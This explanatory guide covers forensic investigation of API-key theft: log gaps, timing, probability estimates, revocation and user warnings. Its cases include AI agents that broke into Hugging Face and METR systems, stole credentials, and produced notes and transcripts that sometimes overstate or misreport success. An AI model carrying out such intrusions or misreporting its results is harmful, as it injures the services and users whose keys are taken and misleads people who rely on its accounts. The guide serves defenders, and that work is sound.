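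The service can revoke keys before investigating, because revoking them leaves the logs intact. It should keep a hash of each revoked key so that it can recognize the key if it later turns up in an agent's transcript or a thief's files.

Some records expire within weeks. Cloudflare keeps traffic and security data for websites on its free and Pro plans for at least 31 days, though some of it was available for only 24 hours before a recent change. A month can be too short. OpenAI told the Australian government on September 10 about an agent's break-in on June 18, 84 days earlier. A website that kept records for 31 days would have lost those from June 18 more than seven weeks before the warning.

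### Matching times, and matching the keys themselves

Two logs can give different times for the same event because of time zones, inaccurate clocks or delays in writing entries. The investigator should convert everything to UTC and estimate the remaining difference from an event that appears in both logs. Wijk and colleagues had to reconstruct the times of messages between OpenAI's agents, and warn that the results may be slightly off. A small error hardly matters when an attack lasts days, but some thieves test a key within ten seconds of taking it. If the two clocks differ by 15 seconds, the test can appear to come before the theft.

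The order of events can rule out a breach as the source of a stolen key. If the issuer saw a stranger using the key on Monday and the intruder first entered the service on Wednesday, the stranger got it somewhere else. The intruder may still have copied the key too.

Matching times is weak evidence in a busy service. As an invented example, take a gateway that reads keys 1,000 times an hour, at random moments. In any ten seconds it makes about 2.8 reads on average, so the chance that at least one read falls in the ten seconds before a given misuse is

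1 − *e*^(−2.8) ≈ 94%.

An investigator would almost always find such a read, whether or not it was connected to the theft. If the service made only one read an hour, the chance of a coincidental match would be about 0.3%, so a match would be strong evidence of a connection.

Finding the key itself is much stronger evidence, since a long random string doesn't turn up in a stranger's files by accident. OpenAI and Hugging Face connected their investigations through credentials in the agents' stored files. Companies that don't want to send each other working keys can compare hashes instead, if both use the same hash function.

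Sometimes all the data a thief stole becomes available. 24tv.ua's *Понад 2500 жертв і терабайти таємниць* (2026) describes data stolen in March 2026 through an attack that passed through LiteLLM. Analysts at two security companies found credentials from more than 2,500 organizations in it and set up websites where a company can look up its own domain. A company that finds one of its keys in stolen data knows that someone took it, even if its own logs have no record of the theft. It may still not know which of its suppliers or machines lost the key, and a match on the domain name alone doesn't identify the key.

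### Classifying the five stages

| Stage | Shown by | Contradicted by | Often unrecorded because |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry | A login, command or request that the owner didn't allow | A complete request log with an innocent explanation for every entry | The exploit looks like a normal request |
| Reading the key | An unexplained read in a database or secret-manager log | A complete log of reads, each matching a user's request | Many services log changes but not reads |
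| Removing it | The key in captured traffic or in the thief's files | Traffic records that leave no room for the key | Logs rarely include the content of replies |
| Testing that it works | A request to the issuer from a stranger | The issuer's full log, if every request came from the owner | The issuer has deleted older entries |
| Using it | Charges or requests that the owner can't explain | The issuer's full log up to the date of revocation | The thief worked through the owner's own machine |

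When a record shows no sign of a stage of the theft, it contradicts that stage only if it covers the whole period and would have included the event. Otherwise the stage is unrecorded. The two cases are easy to confuse because both produce an empty search result.

If a stranger has used a key, someone must have read it and taken it from somewhere. But the absence of misuse in an issuer's log doesn't prove that nobody copied the key, since thieves sometimes wait weeks before using it.

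A record of which programs started which others on a machine can show that keys were read even when a secret manager's log does not. The attackers who read keys from LiteLLM gateways' environment variables may have left nothing in such a log, but Microsoft could still show from its process records that they had read the keys. The gateway's own process had launched a command shell and Python code, and that code picked out the credentials.

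### What ordinary logs leave out

A web server's access log usually has one line per request, with the time, the visitor's address, the page requested, a status code and the size of the reply. It doesn't include the reply itself, so a reply logged as 4,000 bytes might be a login page or 40 API keys of 100 characters each. Services have good reason not to store replies, because attackers could then steal users' keys from the log.

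An investigator who sees status code 200 next to a request for a database can't assume that the thief got all of it, or even part of it. The code means that the server handled the request as successful, but the reply may be an empty list or a page with an error message, or it may be incomplete. For example, a fault in Cloudflare's image service, unrelated to any attack, cut large images short. A reply that should have been two megabytes might arrive with a few hundred kilobytes, yet the service returned code 200 and logged no error.

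Security logs leave out even more, because many record only requests that break a rule. A writer for Search Engine Journal noticed requests meant to find credentials on a website, but the site's security log contained none of them because the site didn't block that traffic. The requests appeared only in a list of AI crawlers, under the name of a nonprofit web archive.

Audit logs, which record what people do in an account, often cover mainly changes. Cloudflare keeps its customers' audit logs for 18 months, but they omit requests that only view something and requests refused with an error code in the 400s. An intruder who looked through an account's settings without changing anything could therefore leave no entry, even for earlier attempts that were refused.

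The same difficulty applies to every flaw that lets a thief read but not write. The thief adds no files, creates no accounts and alters no settings, so comparing the machine with a clean copy does not reveal the theft. The first leak at Hugging Face was of this type.

Reply sizes can at least put an upper bound on how many keys a thief took. If each key consists of 100 random letters and digits, each character carries log₂ 62 ≈ 5.95 bits of information, so even perfect compression can't reduce a key below about 74 bytes. If the replies to an intruder total 30,000 bytes, they can't contain more than about 400 keys. A service with 50,000 keys could then conclude that most of them weren't taken, provided the intruder had no other way to move data out.

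### Four hundred requests for a database

Cloudflare's *Adapting to AI penetration testing orchestrators* (2026) describes ARTEX and similar platforms as increasingly powerful tools for attacking exposed infrastructure. Even a large number of suspicious requests can prove little. For example, Cloudflare did not confirm that the 400 requests for database dumps (complete copies of a database) returned any data. According to Columbus Post, the attackers' token gave access to a whole account and was linked to a compromised system for building and releasing software.

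Four hundred requests an hour is one every nine seconds. The attackers may have been downloading one database after another, or repeating a request that kept failing, which agents do readily. Or most of the requests may have been status checks, because some systems take a while to prepare a dump and have the client check repeatedly whether it is ready. In that case, 400 requests could mean only a handful of dumps.

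The sizes of the replies would help distinguish these possibilities. If all 400 were a few hundred bytes and nearly identical, they were probably errors or status messages. A few replies close to the size of the database would be strong evidence of a theft. If the system delivers finished dumps from a separate storage server, the investigator needs that server's log, because the replies to the original requests would be small even after a successful theft.

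The token's validity is a reason for concern because an attacker with a valid token only has to request something it allows, while one who has to find a flaw may never find one. If the token had permission to copy the database, repeated failure would have to have another cause, such as a malformed request.

### When the evidence is an agent's own account

Amazon could not verify every result in the notes that ARTEX agents sent to its decoys, so the notes may not fully make up for missing logs.

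An agent can be wrong about a theft without intending to mislead. It may mistake an example key from a manual, a decoy, or a key the owner canceled long ago for a live key. It may also take an HTTP 200 response as proof that an exploit worked. Its notes are often summaries, and a few rounds of summarizing them again can turn "probably vulnerable" into "compromised".

Such notes are most useful when they include the key itself. If the key is real, the agent or its operator must have obtained it somehow, and the issuer can check whether anyone tested it. If the notes only name a service and claim success, they still give the service's operator a date and a place to look. According to Cybernews, Amazon published its findings to help organizations investigate for themselves. That was sensible, because Amazon couldn't fully check the notes.

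A transcript is better evidence than notes because it contains the commands and the results they returned, but it can still be wrong. Wijk and colleagues found that about 7% of the transcripts they examined from the Hugging Face attack were inaccurate in places, while OpenAI says that the logs its monitors read were unaffected. An investigator should check any transcript entry the verdict depends on against a record the agent couldn't reach, such as the victim's or key issuer's log.

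### METR's inference from missing errors

In early May 2026, someone warned METR that hackers were targeting it, apparently for money and perhaps to get access to advanced AI models. The hackers made heavy use of AI agents to search for flaws in METR's public systems, and also tried stolen passwords and sent deceptive messages to staff.

During the same period, METR had accidentally left the database behind its public transcript viewer open to read-only queries. The queries were supposed to return only public data, but a bug exposed unpublished evaluation results. The database also contained some results from sensitive models that should never have been there. No API keys were at risk, but a gateway with the same kind of bug could expose its users' keys.

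An independent researcher found the bug and reported it. METR took the interface offline, paid the researcher a bounty, and then had to work out whether the hackers had found the bug first. Its records showed that they had probed the interface in passing. METR concluded that they had probably not obtained the sensitive transcripts. It considered it highly unlikely that they had discovered the bug, worked out how to use it, and found and downloaded the right transcripts without causing a single error message.

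How good is this argument? It depends on how many queries the theft would take and how often the attacker would make a mistake. If a share *r* of the queries cause errors, and the theft takes *n* queries, the chance of no errors at all is

(1 − *r*)*ⁿ*,

assuming that the mistakes are independent. The numbers below are invented.

| Share of queries that cause errors | Queries needed | Chance of a theft without errors |
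|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30 | 4% |
| 10% | 5 | 59% |
| 3% | 30 | 40% |

METR's argument works well in the top row, which resembles the behavior of many agents. Most of the actions that Hugging Face recorded didn't advance the attack. But the intruder on Amazon's decoy tool server took 94 actions without a syntax error, which would be extremely unlikely for an attacker with a 10% error rate. That record is consistent with an error rate of up to about 3%, as in the bottom row. Against such an attacker, the absence of errors is much weaker evidence. Language models are also trained extensively on writing database queries.

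The argument also assumes that METR logged every error and still had the logs. METR widened its logging of database queries only after these incidents, so the earlier records may have been less complete. METR may be able to test the argument by checking whether the researcher who reported the bug left errors in the log, because that person used the bug successfully. Any such errors would give METR an example of what a break-in looks like. If there were none, the hackers could also have used the bug without leaving errors.

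METR switched off the interface soon after the warning and restored it a few days later, still unaware of the bug, but the hackers didn't try it again. This may be better evidence than the missing errors, because thieves who had found a way into unpublished data would probably have come back for more, unless they already had all they wanted. Neither argument would be enough alone, but together they make a theft improbable, and METR's confidence seems justified.

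### Joining the agents' log to the victim's

Hugging Face was in a much better position than METR because it recovered a log of what the attacking agents had done and could combine it with its own. It used the two to reconstruct about 17,600 actions. The agents' log shows what they tried to do and the server's log shows how the server responded, so an action that appears in both is about as well established as an investigator can hope for. Transcripts at OpenAI later provided a partial check, as Wijk and colleagues found that the agents lost access on July 13, the day Hugging Face reports cutting them off.

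No one could have read that many entries quickly, so Hugging Face gave them to AI agents running on GLM-5.2, the model it hosted itself. The agents reconstructed the timeline, listed the credentials that the attackers had touched, and separated real damage from decoys. The company estimates that this took hours instead of days. Speed is important because thieves may be using stolen keys in the meantime.

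Faster analysis is less reliable. Wijk and colleagues spent roughly $400,000 worth of computing credits over six days on about 1,300 very long transcripts. They had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, which they call "often-unreliable", and their data was missing a small fraction of the activity of the agents under investigation. The investigators also misread the records themselves. They first thought that "PHASEONE" in the agents' messages was a stage of a project, and learned only on their third visit to OpenAI that it was the name of an agent.

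An investigator can estimate an AI analyst's error rate by checking a random sample of its work. If a person reads 300 of the actions that the AI marked as harmless and finds no errors, the true error rate is probably below 1%. But 1% of 17,600 actions is still 176, and a single missed action could be the one that copied the key table. Sampling is therefore good enough for an overall timeline, but searching every record for the exact string is a better way to find out whether a particular key was exposed, because it requires no judgment from a model.

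### Reaching a verdict

A theft is confirmed if the records show that the intruder obtained a user's key from this service, for example if the key is found in the intruder's files along with the request that returned it. Misuse of a key can also confirm a theft if its owner gave it to no other service and stored no other copy. A theft is probable if there is proof that the intruder read the keys but no record of the keys leaving the service, or if the intruder claims to have a key and the issuer confirms that it works.

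If the intruder could have reached the keys and the service's records wouldn't show whether they were read or removed, the service can't rule out theft. To rule it out, the service needs complete records of every route to the keys for the whole period of the intrusion, with no unexplained reads. It can also rule out the theft of usable keys if the intruder reached only hashes, or reached encrypted keys but could not have obtained the encryption key.

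| Case | Verdict | Record that decides it |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face's production credentials | Confirmed | OpenAI found credentials in its agents' files that Hugging Face recognized |
| Railway customers' AI keys | Confirmed | Database logs of the attackers selecting keys, followed by charges |
| Services in the ARTEX agents' notes | Probable if the notes contain a working key, otherwise not excluded | The issuer's log of tests |
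| Database that attackers tried to copy about 400 times | Not excluded | Requests, without confirmed replies |
| METR's sensitive transcripts | Not excluded, but improbable | No errors and no return visit |

Theft was "not excluded" in both the Cloudflare and METR cases, although it seems much more likely in one than in the other. The phrase means that the records can't rule out theft, and it covers everything from a remote possibility to an even chance. A service deciding whether to replace keys also needs a rough probability.

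### How far a clean log lowers the probability

Before searching the logs, the investigator estimates the chance *p* that the intruder took the keys, based on what the intruder could reach and seemed to want. The other number needed is *q*, the chance that the logs would show a theft if there had been one. If the search finds nothing, and the logs never show a theft that didn't happen, the remaining chance is

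*p*(1 − *q*) ÷ [*p*(1 − *q*) + (1 − *p*)].

In an invented example, *p* is 20% and the logs would show a theft 60% of the time. The top of the fraction is then 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08 and the bottom is 0.08 + 0.8 = 0.88, so the chance of theft is about 9%. If the logs would show a theft 95% of the time, the chance falls to 1.2%. If they would never show one, searching them leaves the chance at 20%.

The result depends on the estimate of *q*, which people tend to set too high because they think of the thefts that their logs are designed to catch. A service can test its logs by planting keys in a copy of its system, having its staff or an agent steal them in various ways, and asking an investigator who wasn't told the details to find the thefts. If the investigator finds 19 out of 20, *q* is probably between 75% and nearly 100%. At 75%, the remaining chance of theft is 5.9%, almost five times what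 it is at 95%. The tests should include thefts that only read data, because those are where a new exploit is most likely to go unnoticed.

Searching a second log helps if it can reveal thefts that the first does not. Two independent logs that each reveal 60% of thefts would together reveal 84%. If neither showed a theft, the chance that keys had been taken would be 3.8%, compared with 9% after searching only one. Two logs written by the same server may have the same gaps, in which case the second adds very little.

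### When to revoke

If replacing a key costs $20 and a stolen key that stays active costs $5,000, both invented figures, replacing the key is worthwhile whenever the chance of theft exceeds

$20 ÷ $5,000 = 0.4%.

Both results above are well over this limit, so the service should revoke the keys whether its logs are mediocre or good.

| Chance that the logs would show a theft | Chance of theft after a clean search | Expected loss per key left active |
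|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | $1,000 |
| 60% | 9.1% | $455 |
| 95% | 1.2% | $62 |
| 99% | 0.25% | $12 |

Leaving the keys alone is the better choice only in the bottom row. If the chance of theft was 20% before the search, more than about 98% of thefts would have to be detectable in the logs for a clean search to justify doing nothing. Few services can claim that for a previously unknown flaw. The search is still worth doing because it can show how the intruder got in, but replacing the keys shouldn't wait for the result.

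A key built into thousands of customers' devices might cost $200 to replace, including the cost of outages, which would raise the limit to 4%. The service would then still revoke the key after the 9% result, but not after the 1.2% result. The starting estimate matters too. If logs catch 95% of thefts, a service that initially put the chance of theft at 5% would put it below 0.4% after a clean search, and could reasonably keep keys that cost $20 to replace.

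Cloudflare's *2023년 추수감사절 보안 사고*, the company's account of a break-in around Thanksgiving 2023, shows the danger of revoking only some stolen credentials. That October, attackers who had breached the login company Okta obtained thousands of Cloudflare's credentials. Cloudflare replaced nearly all of them but missed one access token and three service accounts. In mid-November, an attacker began using those four to read the company's internal wiki, bug database and some of its source code.

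After that, Cloudflare replaced all of its production credentials, more than 5,000, although it believed the attacker's access had been limited and later confirmed this. It also searched 4,893 systems for signs of intrusion. At the invented price of $20 each, replacing the credentials would have cost $100,000, which would pay for itself if it kept 20 stolen ones from being used. It is doubtful that an attacker would have had 20 more, but four had been enough for this intrusion.

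A service should also check that revocation worked, because a new key gives no protection while the old one still works. The owner can do this by trying each old key and confirming that the issuer refuses it. 24tv.ua reports that nearly five months after the LiteLLM thefts of March 2026, the independent researcher Kevin Beaumont found that some of the stolen keys were still valid, even though affected organizations had announced that they had replaced everything.

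### When users must be told

A service can cancel the keys it issued, but usually only the user or the model provider can cancel a key that the provider issued. The service can get those keys revoked only by warning people, so it should send a warning whenever the chance of theft is high enough to justify replacing the keys. In the example above, that threshold is 0.4%, so a warning is justified even when theft is very unlikely.

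This limit stays the same even if many users ignore the warning. If half of them do nothing, the warning prevents half as much loss, but the users also spend half as much on replacing keys. However, a warning embarrasses the service, while a stolen key costs its users money, so a service that considers only its own interests will wait for more proof than its users would want.

Some services do warn users before confirming that keys were taken. After the hosting company Vercel announced a breach on April 19, 2026, AI Stats, a small service, replaced its own internal secrets. By April 21 it had found no evidence that anyone had accessed its users' data, but it still recommended that all customers replace their API keys, according to its *Security Notice* (2026). Hugging Face gave its users similar advice in July. In the two thefts that Wiz traced, heavy use of the keys began on the fourth day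 in one case and after a week in the other, so a warning within three days would have come before nearly all of the charges.

The law may also require a warning. Under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, a company must tell people without undue delay if a breach of their personal data is likely to put them at high risk. It doesn't have to tell them if encryption makes the data unintelligible to whoever took it, which is another reason to establish whether the thief also got the encryption key. The rule may cover an API key that opens an account containing personal data. Other countries have different rules, and a contract with a business customer can set a stricter deadline, so a service should find out what applies to it before it has a breach.

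The warning should list which keys were at risk and from what date, so that users can check their own records for unfamiliar requests. It should also identify which systems the intruder reached. When thieves used a supplier's stolen credentials to read Cloudflare's customer records, Cloudflare specified that they had reached only its support cases. Customers who had pasted a key into a support request could then work out that it was at risk, even though no one had broken into the system where Cloudflare stores keys.

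If a service warns users of a possible theft and adds only "We have no evidence that anyone took your keys", they can't tell whether it searched complete records or had none. Users can judge the risk better if the service tells them which records it searched, what period they cover, and whether those records would show someone reading a key.
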